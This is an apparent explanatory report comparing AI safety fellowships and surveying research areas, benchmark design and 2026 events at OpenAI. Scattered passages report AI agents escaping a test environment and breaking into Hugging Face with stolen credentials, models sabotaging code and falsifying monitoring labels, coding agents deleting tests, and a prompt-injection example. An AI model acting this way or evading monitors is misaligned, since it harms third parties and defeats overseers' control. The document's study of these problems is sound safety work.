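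| Mentors | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff | Mostly staff of nonprofits | Staff of labs, nonprofits and government institutes |
| Access to models | Mainly open models and public APIs; no internal access | Mainly open models and public APIs | No special access promised | No special access promised |
| Required output | A substantial result, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset | A public result, such as a paper, is the goal | A research project | A research plan and a presentation |
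| Who selects | OpenAI, after an interview with possible mentors | Constellation manages applications and interviews for Anthropic | Constellation, after tests and an interview | Mentors and applicants rank each other |

OpenAI and Anthropic offer the same weekly stipend and almost the same computing budget. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week in March 2026, before OpenAI launched its program, and the University of Chicago listed the same figure in July. An OpenAI fellow earns about $14,000 more in total only because the program is nearly four weeks longer.

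OpenAI may have deliberately matched Anthropic's figure, or Constellation may have suggested it, knowing it from Anthropic's program. The two programs probably worked from a common text, because Anthropic's posting describes suitable applicants in the same words as OpenAI's form, which Scholars World copied. Anthropic adds that applicants should be interested in working there full-time. OpenAI's form has no such condition, so on paper OpenAI is recruiting for itself less openly.

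Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week in the United States and less abroad. A fellow in Britain gets £2,310 a week, which would equal the American stipend only if the pound were worth $1.67, well above its recent value. A fellow in Canada gets 4,300 Canadian dollars a week.

### What the differences mean for an applicant

For someone leaving a well-paid job, the stipend may determine which fellowship they can take. Over a full year, the OpenAI and Anthropic rate would come to about $200,000, compared with about $101,000 at Astra and $83,000 at MATS. A software engineer with a mortgage might manage on the OpenAI or Anthropic stipend but not on the other two, while a recent graduate might live comfortably on any of them.

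Astra's stipend works out to about $1,940 a week, $340 more than MATS pays, but MATS also provides housing. Anyone who would otherwise pay more than about $1,470 a month in rent is financially better off at MATS while the program lasts, even before counting travel and meals. Constellation paid for housing in Astra's first cohort but doesn't list it among the current benefits.

MATS also offers the most time to fellows who stay on. It pays $7,680 a month during the extension and continues to cover computing. A fellow who stays for six more months earns about $65,000 over roughly nine months, close to what an Anthropic fellow in the US earns in four. The extra time helps if a project's first experiments fail. A fellow who spends ten weeks finding out that a monitoring method doesn't work has too little time left in the 12-week program to try another, but could do so during an extension. Extensions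 aren't guaranteed, so a person who gives up a job for MATS can only count on 12 weeks of pay.

OpenAI's 21 weeks are better than Anthropic's four months for the same reason, but Anthropic has said extensions are possible, so a fellow whose project is going well might get more time there. OpenAI hasn't mentioned extensions.

Some fellowships are closed to researchers who need a visa. For a researcher in India with no right to work in the US, UK or Canada, OpenAI, Astra and MATS can all help with a J-1 visa for Berkeley. Anthropic can't, and it requires even remote fellows to live in one of the three countries and have permission to work there. MATS suggests London to people who have trouble getting an American visa, but it doesn't help with British visas, so London is only an option for those who can already work in Britain. LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London, is another option for them.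 It puts fellows in small teams and pays £15,000, according to cleverhack.

The programs' dates also limit which ones a person can do. Astra and OpenAI's fellowship run on the same days, so nobody can do both. MATS's autumn program, from September 28 to December 4, fell entirely within OpenAI's term, and its applications closed on June 7, up to seven weeks before OpenAI notified successful applicants. A careful applicant would therefore have applied to MATS without waiting for OpenAI's answer. Anyone OpenAI turned down could still have applied for MATS's winter program until September 6. Anthropic reviews applications as they arrive and starts new cohorts throughout the year, which is easier for people who can't plan nine months ahead.

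The computing budgets matter less to the choice because they are so close. An applicant who needs $12,000 a month to retrain open-weight models could do the project in any of the four programs. None of them promises access to a lab's unreleased models, not even the higher-paying programs at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Programs run by labs and by nonprofits

OpenAI and Anthropic run their own fellowships with help from Constellation, which also runs Astra. MATS runs a program with mentors from many organizations, including both labs. These arrangements affect which projects a fellow can do and what happens if the fellow falls out with a mentor.

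A lab that runs a fellowship controls the money, the mentors and the list of subjects. Anthropic describes its fellows' work as research on some of the company's highest-priority questions. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with them. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, a project critical of the lab would need a mentor who works for that lab.

Fellows at nonprofits don't have complete freedom either. Astra's host organizations also pitch projects, and MATS applicants choose a stream because of its mentors' agenda. But these programs include some mentors who don't work for any lab. An Astra fellow could test OpenAI's models under a mentor from Redwood Research, and neither the mentor's salary nor the fellow's stipend would come from OpenAI.

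Influence within Astra is also concentrated, however. Of the 34 mentors Constellation lists for strategy and governance, 13 work for Coefficient Giving, the foundation that funds Constellation. Five of the eight mentors for experiments who don't come from a lab are at Redwood, which shares a co-founder with Constellation. Astra fellows are well placed to criticize a lab, but those who think Coefficient Giving spends its money badly may find it harder to get a mentor.

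Constellation selects Astra's fellows and is Anthropic's official recruiting partner, whereas OpenAI said it would review its own applications. How Constellation evaluates applicants can therefore affect admission to more than one program. Astra, for example, encourages applicants to name a reference from Constellation's network when they can. This makes references easier for Constellation to judge, but it favors people who already know someone in the field.

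OpenAI researchers also mentor at MATS, so the two programs overlap. MATS lists 18 people from OpenAI in a stream called "OpenAI Safety Team", two more than the fellowship's own list. Nine people are on both lists, including Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring AI agents, and Micah Carroll, who studies deception by AI systems. The MATS list is tentative, and some people on it may not take a fellow.

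An applicant who wants to work with Korbak can therefore apply to OpenAI's fellowship or to MATS. OpenAI's fellowship pays more than twice as much a week and lasts nine weeks longer than the basic MATS program. MATS provides a research manager and housing, and continues to pay the fellow if the relationship with OpenAI goes wrong. Either way, the fellow depends on an OpenAI employee for daily advice and probably for a reference.

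The MATS stream is also more specific about the work. Its description includes interpretability, which OpenAI left out of its fellowship's priorities, and says fellows can produce production-quality software as their final output. One suggested project would use data from products in use to build tests for monitoring a model's reasoning. However, the list is based on the mentors' own current work, so it doesn't guarantee that MATS fellows will see OpenAI's data.

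### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind has no known equivalent of the OpenAI and Anthropic fellowships. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* reports that Google and DeepMind run student researcher programs and fellowships that place people on research teams for several months. These programs cover many areas of AI, including safety. A student in one may get closer to Google's own research than an OpenAI fellow gets to OpenAI's. But a 40-year-old cybersecurity expert who wants to change fields isn't a student and has no guarantee of a place on a safety project.

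That person could still work with a Google DeepMind researcher through MATS, which names the company among its main sources of mentors. Google DeepMind gets some of the benefit of a fellowship without running one, although MATS sets the stipend and makes the offers.

Microsoft and Meta have no known equivalent either. Campus Technology describes academic partnerships, grants and residency-style programs at both, often for work on responsible AI and reliability. A university team may be able to use such a grant, but it is little help to someone without a university post who needs a stipend and a mentor. Microsoft also contributes to the Alignment Project, which funds research but doesn't match newcomers with Microsoft staff.

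### Residencies and research credits

Labs and nonprofits have recently added programs for more experienced people. In November 2026 Anthropic was accepting applications for a residency aimed at professors, founders of technical companies and senior engineers. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning, and residents get time for self-study. Residencies last six weeks, three months or six months and pay an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. The lowest rate is about 75% more per week than the stipend Anthropic pays its fellows.

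Anthropic argues that choosing good research questions matters more as AI models improve, and that senior people from other fields are often good at this. If so, a program like OpenAI's, which asks for strong Python skills, may be testing applicants for work that AI agents increasingly do. But OpenAI also asks for technical judgment, and a person who can't read the code may not notice when an agent's experiment is wrong.

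Residents work with frontier models, preferably at Anthropic's San Francisco offices. It is unclear from the call whether these include unreleased models. Another Anthropic program, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law, who test and improve how its model Claude reasons in their fields. They get $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and internal evaluation tools, which Anthropic doesn't offer in its main fellowship. They must already have permission to work in the US. Much of this work aims to make Claude better at hard questions, so it only partly overlaps with safety research.

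In August 2026, MATS announced a residency for experienced researchers to spend six to 24 months on their own agenda. MATS says it wants residents to be able to take risks without worrying about unconventional results. The residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no preset limit on computing, and will take up to 30 people a year, according to cleverhack. The lowest salary is less per week than an OpenAI fellow's stipend, but a two-year residency leaves time for questions that can't be answered in 21 weeks, such as whether a safeguard still works after several generations of models.

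Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, offers only computing support. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for retraining open-weight models. The company suggests projects such as building safeguards into a model and then checking whether further training removes them. It also wants to know whether a model can be made better at defending computers without becoming equally good at attacking them.

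The credits don't cover living costs, so they mostly suit people who already have a salary or a university place. A doctoral student could use them to retrain one model hundreds of times with different amounts of harmful data and find the point at which its safeguards fail. OpenAI is closing its retraining service to customers in January 2027, so a researcher who needs to retrain models may be able to do more with these credits than with the same amount for OpenAI's models.

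## The research areas and what can be studied without internal access

OpenAI named seven priority areas for its fellows but didn't define them in the announcement. The areas overlap, so a project on AI agents that handle customer records could fall under several. A fellow's options in each area depend on whether the question concerns AI models in general or OpenAI's own models, users and records.

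### Safety evaluation

A safety evaluation can miss any failure that its designers didn't think of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to bring out bad behavior. It also discusses models that recognize a test and may behave differently outside it.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, described a way for OpenAI to find failures that nobody had thought to test for:

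1. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse.
2. The judges work out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change.
3. They group the problems they find into common themes.

Conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT didn't ask what the user meant before writing one that deleted entire rows. The mistake only became clear when the user ran the macro and complained.

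Sheahan also tested the judges on a mix of real conversations and conversations in which people had tried to provoke bad behavior. Each judge rated the severity of problems from 0 to 7, and human experts supplied ratings for comparison. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than the older o1. The test set contained more bad behavior than ordinary traffic does, so these results don't show how many false alarms the judges would raise in daily use. The method is also likely to miss failures that users enjoy, such as flattery.

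A fellow couldn't have searched ChatGPT's conversations, but could have tested the judges on conversations that people had published or donated. This would have shown whether the method works, but not what is going wrong in ChatGPT.

### Ethics

Ethics researchers study how a model should behave when people's interests or values conflict, and whether it does. OpenAI updated the Model Spec in October 2026, and the new version has five values that can conflict: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT gave increasingly aggressive advice on how to do it. The advice was faithful to the user's intent but went against the girl's interests. The judges noticed the conversation because the user became anxious, so they might have missed the same advice to a cheerful user.

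Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* presents four case studies of frontier models from several developers. The models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, and coached whistleblowers. The whistleblower case is the hardest to judge because people disagree about when an AI system should help someone expose an employer.

A fellow could run similar case studies through public APIs, but a case study can't show how often a behavior happens. A social scientist could write 200 versions of the whistleblower case, varying the seriousness of the wrongdoing and the strength of the evidence, and give them to both the models and a panel of people to see where they disagree. Only someone with the training records could find out which part of the training caused the disagreement.

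### Robustness

An AI agent must be robust to hostile inputs, including prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, an agent booking a hotel might open a web page containing a line that tells it to forward the user's email. The agent should treat that line as part of the page's text and not follow it.

OpenAI says its IH-Challenge training teaches models to give priority to trusted instructions and makes them more resistant to prompt injection. IH stands for instruction hierarchy, a ranking of the sources a model should obey when their instructions conflict.

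A fellow could train an open-weight model in the same way and measure the change. With OpenAI's own models, a fellow could usually only measure how often an attack succeeds, because fine-tuning is closed to new users, according to OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*. A good project would also check that the training hasn't made the model reject legitimate instructions. An agent that ignores every instruction in a document is safe from prompt injection but can't follow a recipe when a user asks it to.

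### Scalable mitigations

A mitigation is scalable if it still works and remains practical as models become more capable and more people use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists several that the company uses together: alignment training, sandboxes that isolate a model from other systems, safeguards that block dangerous requests, and monitoring.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported the overhead of a new monitoring system that OpenAI introduced after pausing some of its frontier training. With that overhead, work that used to take 100 units of computing takes 120, so a fixed supply of chips does about 17% less useful work. The 20% overhead is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI pledged to superintelligence alignment in 2023.

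Fellows could look for cheaper arrangements. For example, a small model could read everything and pass only suspicious cases to a large one. At OpenAI's standard rates, GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 to read a million tokens (the pieces of words in which models process text), and the small GPT-6 Luna costs about 10 cents. Reading a billion tokens would cost $8,000 with Astra alone. If Luna read everything and passed on 5%, the cost would be

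$100 for Luna + $400 for Astra = $500

plus a little for their written verdicts. The saving has a price in missed cases. If Luna passes on 90% of the harmful cases and Astra recognizes 95% of those, the pair catches only 85.5%. A fellow could measure this trade-off on made-up records of agents at work, but only OpenAI can check how well the arrangement handles its real traffic.

### Privacy-preserving safety methods

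These methods are meant to detect or prevent harm while exposing as little as possible about the people who use a model. The two aims conflict because a monitor that processes more user data usually detects more harm.

Sheahan used only conversations from users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. AI judges searched the conversations, and she removed direct quotations from the published examples. These steps limit what other people see, but OpenAI's systems still process the full text. The search leaves out everyone who opted out. If doctors and lawyers opt out more often than other people, it will tend to miss the failures that affect them.

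The study depended on internal data, so a fellow couldn't have done it. But a fellow could measure how much a privacy method hinders the detection of safety problems. The fellow could take 1,000 conversations that people have agreed to share, remove names, places and other identifying details from a copy, and run the same judge on both sets. If the judge found 80 of 100 known problems in the originals and 72 in the copies, the privacy method would have reduced detections by eight.

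The type of detail removed probably matters. One of Sheahan's users had felt an earthquake, and ChatGPT confidently described a different one in another place. A judge could hardly spot that mistake in a copy without place names.

### Agentic oversight

Long tasks give an AI agent more chances to do something its user doesn't want. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for such tasks, used by a few staff, failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests hadn't covered. The company paused access, then wrote new tests and began monitoring the whole course of a task before it restored limited access.

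A fellow couldn't have made this discovery, because the model was in internal use, but fellows can use what OpenAI publishes afterward. In September 2026 the company released six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A fellow could turn each report into a test and run it on other companies' models.

Much recent work on oversight concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe five conditions for monitoring it successfully:

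1. The model must need written reasoning for complex work.
2. People must be able to read the reasoning.
3. It must match the computation that produced the answer.
4. The monitor must notice harmful behavior in it.
5. The monitor must do better with the reasoning than with the agent's actions alone.

Even a perfect monitor of an agent's written reasoning helps detect a plan only if the agent writes the plan down and its actions don't already make it obvious.

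Davies and Bearman chose one indicator for each condition from a list of 21 candidates, then checked whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed them. No company disclosed all five, but each indicator was disclosed by at least one. Davies did the work during the ERA Fellowship in Cambridge. It used public documents, so an OpenAI fellow could have done it too.

The subject became more urgent in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported in its system card "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". According to press reports, Astra uses a looped design, which lets a model do more reasoning internally before it writes anything. OpenAI hasn't fully confirmed this.

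Outsiders can study the general question on models whose design they know. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures whether a monitor can tell that a change to the input, such as a hint, caused a model's success:

monitorability score = share of successful runs with the hint that the monitor flags / smallest share that the hint must have caused

The highest possible score is 1. Suppose a model passes 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it. The hint must have caused at least half of the successes. If the monitor flags 40% of all the successes with the hint, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

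A monitor that flagged every run would get a perfect score on this formula. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses a stricter measure, g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so the same monitor would score zero.

The g-mean² measure comes from Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, who published a set of monitorability tests in 2025 and released part of it publicly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied those tests to two of Google's Gemma models, one that writes a word at a time and DiffusionGemma, which refines a whole passage in stages. The two were about equally easy to monitor, although DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning, which usually makes monitoring harder. One type of test produced no result because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only public dataset of that type.

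A fellow could have run that comparison, and could also use a simpler measure from Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt that lets any capable model rate how easily a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer. They warn that the measure doesn't replace tests with deliberately evasive models.

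### High-severity misuse

High-severity misuse means using AI for something that could kill many people or do widespread damage, such as making a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. A safeguard that fails once in 100 attempts isn't good enough against such misuse, though it may be against insults.

Many of the relevant abilities are also valuable. For example, OpenAI built an automated system that found and confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux operating system and wrote fixes for them. Each flaw could let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain greater control of it, so finding one helps whoever learns of it first.

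An outsider would struggle to repeat the Linux project. OpenAI lists its specialized model for this work, GPT-6 Cyber, under a "Trusted Access" program, at twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. The fellowship's public terms don't mention that program. If fellows use the ordinary models, the safeguards may block legitimate research requests. In its separate research credits program, OpenAI tells safety researchers that its usage policies still apply to them.

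Fellows can more easily measure harmless skills that also matter for misuse. OpenAI's BioBasicsBench has 100 tasks on reading raw experimental data and doing everyday laboratory work. A fellow could make a similar benchmark with help from biologists. A high score wouldn't show that a model could help make a weapon, but a very low one would be somewhat reassuring.

Another approach is to control what a model knows. Anthropic studied a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which can be used for good or harm, to separate parts of a model that the developer can switch on or off. Fellows could try this on a small model, but they couldn't afford to train a large one from scratch.

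### The case for more than API access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues argued that auditors can't check an AI system properly if they can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Such tests can prove that a failure exists, but no number of them can rule one out without further assumptions. There are far too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

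An auditor with the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model toward a failure, which reduces the need to guess. The auditor can also retrain the model slightly to see whether a harmful ability that safety training had hidden comes back.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might change its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor with API access can collect many conversations and look for pandering. An auditor who can see inside the model can also check whether its internal numerical values reveal the user's politics. If a good enough search finds no sign of them, that is stronger evidence against pandering than conversations in which none appears, because the model would need that information to tailor its answers. They acknowledge that the tools for such searches are still imperfect.

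Records from outside the model, such as those on its training and testing, help explain its failures. If they show that the people who rated the model's answers during training came from a narrow group, for instance, an auditor would know which biases to look for. The company's own results would show the auditor which problems the company had already tested for.

Labs worry that deeper access would expose their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses remotely without copying the weights, or work in secure rooms at the company under confidentiality agreements. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities. But AI had no comparable international agency when the paper appeared.

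*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about API access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries test the system as it behaves in practice, the same test works on models with different designs, and the risk of a leak is lower. The two papers disagree less than their emphasis suggests. Neither treats queries as useless, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs more than API access.

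Newer models have made the problem harder. Davies and Bearman point out that outsiders can't reproduce a lab's monitorability scores without the model's raw reasoning. They also want qualified outsiders to see details of a model's design, because readable reasoning is less reassuring if the model doesn't need it. Labs have some good reasons to withhold both. Rivals could train their own models on the reasoning, and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

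Davies and Bearman recommend repeating their audit with evaluators inside the companies or with an independent verification organization. OpenAI's embedded assessors, who started in November 2026, are closer to this arrangement than its fellows are.

### What researchers have done with public models

Casper and colleagues were writing about audits, but fellows don't have to certify that GPT-6.2 Astra is safe. They can study how a type of failure arises, or build a test that other people will use. A model that anyone can obtain is often better for this because other researchers can repeat the work.

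Some of the evidence in Casper and colleagues' own paper came from research of this kind. Researchers had found that retraining a language model on a few harmful examples could remove most of its safety training. Others had developed attacks on open-weight models that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. These results mattered to the companies that sold closed models, and researchers did not need a job at a frontier lab to produce them.

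Fellows have also done well under similar limits. Anthropic counts the discovery of subliminal learning among its fellows' published work. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to it.

This is good evidence that fellows can do important work. Casper and colleagues' point about audits still applies, because a finding on an open-weight model may not hold for a closed one. OpenAI's withdrawal of retraining makes it harder to check whether it does.

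Researchers can do much work on evaluation, ethics and robustness with API access alone, and open-weight models also let them run experiments on training. The lack of internal access most limits work on agentic oversight and privacy, where the best evidence is in OpenAI's reasoning traces and users' conversations.

### What a benchmark would cost

A benchmark is one of the outputs that OpenAI suggested, and a fellow could build one without internal access. Suppose a fellow writes 500 tasks that test whether coding agents delete tests they can't pass. Each of five models attempts every task 10 times, and each run uses 20,000 tokens:

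500 tasks × 10 runs × 20,000 tokens × 5 models = 500 million tokens

The price depends on how many input and output tokens the models use, since output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. The table is based on an even split between the two and OpenAI's standard rates in early December 2026.

| Model | Price per million tokens read | Price per million tokens written | Cost of 5,000 runs |
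|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $2,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $600 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $3,000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $600 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 | $5 | $300 |
| Total | | | $6,900 |

The total is less than half the $15,000 a fellow can use in a month. It would rise to about $11,500 if the models wrote nearly all the tokens. Having GPT-6.2 Sol read and grade every run would add about $1,000. OpenAI charges half the standard rate for work sent in batches, but batching suits single questions better than agents that have to wait for each result before the next step.

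For long tasks that use 200,000 tokens a run, the same design would cost $69,000, nearly all the computing money available for the whole fellowship. The fellow would have to use fewer runs or cheaper models.

Writing the tasks may be harder than paying for the runs. If each takes an hour to write and check, 500 tasks would take twelve and a half weeks of full-time work, more than half the fellowship. AI models can draft them faster, but the fellow still has to check that each task works and differs from the others.

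### How precise the benchmark would be

Each model completes 5,000 runs across 500 tasks. The fellow wants to draw conclusions about such tasks in general, so the independent units are the tasks, not the runs. If a model deletes the tests in one task nine times out of ten, the repeated runs mostly provide evidence about that task, and little about how the model would behave on a new one.

The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the result, is

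standard error = √((B + W/m) / n)

Here n is the number of tasks and m the number of runs per task. B is the variance in failure rate between tasks, and W is the variance in outcome between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the W term.

Suppose a model fails in half of all runs, the rate at which chance matters most. B and W then add up to 0.25. If they are equal, each is 0.125, and

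√((0.125 + 0.125/10) / 500) = 0.0166

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 3.3 percentage points either way. A fellow who wrongly treated all 5,000 runs as independent would report 1.4 points, making the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

The next table uses the same assumptions to compare ways of designing the benchmark.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Runs per model | 95% margin of error |
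|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | ±3.3 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | ±2.4 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | ±1.4 points |

For the same money, 1,000 tasks with five runs each give a better estimate than 500 with ten. Even an unlimited number of runs on the 500 tasks would only reduce the margin of error to 3.1 points. The tasks also have to differ from one another. If the fellow wrote 50 tasks and made ten slight variations of each, and all ten variations of a task had the same failure rate, the margin would be almost 10 points.

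Repeated runs are more useful for comparing models. All five models attempt the same tasks, so the fellow can compare two of them task by task, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. If the two models' failure rates across tasks have a correlation of 0.8, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 2.4 points, compared with 4.6 points if their results are treated as unrelated. A five-point gap would then be fairly convincing.

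The design is much weaker for rare failures. If a model deleted no tests in the 500 tasks, it could still reliably delete them in up to about 0.6% of similar tasks. An agent that handles a million such tasks a year could then fail as many as 6,000 times.

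## The fellowship begins: outsiders and access to OpenAI, September to December 2026

The fellows began work on September 14, 2026, with the same access to OpenAI's models as a paying customer. Two days earlier, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators much deeper access. In the third week of the fellowship, OpenAI fired two of the employees it had listed as potential mentors. In November, it gave four organizations part of the access Altman had promised.

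### The first cohort

OpenAI didn't announce in April how many fellows it would take. The Associated Press report on the firings and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) both cover the company's dealings with outside safety researchers during the term, but neither mentions the fellowship, so the number of fellows and their names, mentors and projects remain unconfirmed. Details may appear first on fellows' personal pages or in the acknowledgments of their papers.

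By December 4 the fellows had worked for 12 of their 21 weeks, so a lack of published research wouldn't be a bad sign. A fellow who spent six weeks writing test tasks and another six running them would only now be checking the results, and might not have a paper to submit until late January.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the Associated Press, the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. A coding agent that deletes its tests fails in a similar way, but these agents harmed another company.

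OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after the attack. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the two groups had six days at the company, and that critics thought OpenAI gave METR too little time and access. METR published a detailed report in late August.

Other incidents took longer to become public. OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. Around the start of October, OpenAI announced that it had alerted more than 100 organizations to "misaligned agent activity". One incident involved the Australian government, which OpenAI's agents had now targeted twice. According to Nolan, OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such attacks.

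The wiki case suggests that outsiders, including fellows, can sometimes catch a misbehaving agent without a lab's help, at least when it acts on a public website. But the best evidence of the cause is in OpenAI's records.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs called for "pacing" AI development, which Altman said was different from stopping it. The first step was to let outside evaluators work inside the labs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the companies have committed to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. The idea also had support among OpenAI's staff, 394 of whom signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

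Anthropic pledged to let organizations such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. On September 12, Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

An earlier review of Anthropic's work shows how far this could go beyond existing practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed the company's claims using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions. A reviewer who sees only a company's report can find weak arguments in it, but can't easily discover facts the company left out. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic's pledge and expected different terms in future.

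Neither "employee-like" nor "employee-level" has a fixed meaning. An engineer at a large company can usually talk to any colleague but can't open every file. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on September 21 by a nonprofit that studies AI governance, takes employee-like access to cover a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also recommends that labs start with three subjects:

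- how they monitor AI agents used inside the company
- the security controls and permissions that limit those agents
- the alignment of their models

OpenAI published its own plan the next day. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the document, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts. The plan relies on safety claims and safety cases. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that can be tested against evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, built from such claims, that the company is adequately managing the risks of a given activity.

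For example, OpenAI might claim that its monitoring catches 95% of an agent's attempts to leave a test environment, provided the agent's written reasoning is readable. An assessor could measure the detection rate, check whether the reasoning is readable, and find out whether staff kept the monitor running, since a monitor that works well in a test gives no protection when somebody has switched it off.

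OpenAI also wanted assessors to examine whether its training methods reinforce deception or reward hacking, and whether its safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Labs would have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could request redactions. OpenAI proposed these limits on publication ten days after Altman's promise, before it had announced any of the four assessments.

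Apollo Research warned on September 30 that embedded evaluations might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a lab's decisions. It wanted evaluators to test specific safety claims and report the results publicly.

### The dismissals

OpenAI confirmed on October 1 that it had parted ways with three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bloomberg reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

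All three had worked on subjects related to the promise of outside access. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, studied alignment evaluations and whether people can monitor a model's chain of thought.

The three gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders in ways that went beyond their jobs. Their explanations differ:

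- **Korbak** was in close contact with METR because the investigation required it. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. By his account, he kept his managers informed, believed that senior staff supported the work, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
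- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she asked OpenAI to remove this access when she no longer needed it, but its IT staff failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Wang's explanation doesn't involve sharing information with outsiders, so describing the three cases as a single leak is misleading. The letter also denies that any of the three people gave *The Information* the material for an article about less monitorable model designs.

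OpenAI replied on October 9 that the firings followed a "breach of trust" and "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies, but the Associated Press noted that the company gave no more specific reasons. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Much of the dispute is about whether the policies were clear. The letter describes the Hugging Face investigation as unprecedented and says OpenAI developed its internal rules as it went along. If so, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still broken a written rule, or OpenAI could have punished him under a rule it adopted later. The policies in force in August and his messages to METR would help settle this. Records of Wang's request to remove the email access would help settle her case.

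Congressman Greg Casar said OpenAI appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that California law generally protects employees who report concerns to the government or inside their company, but not those who tell private organizations or the press. Bullock withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

### What the dismissals could mean for fellows

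Korbak and Wang were on the fellowship's list of 16 potential mentors, but that doesn't show that either had taken a fellow. MATS also listed Korbak as a mentor, along with his OpenAI colleague Micah Carroll, though this doesn't show that Korbak was supervising anyone in September. Projects the two suggested for MATS included training agents to show more of their reasoning and building monitors that can look up extra information and question the agent they watch.

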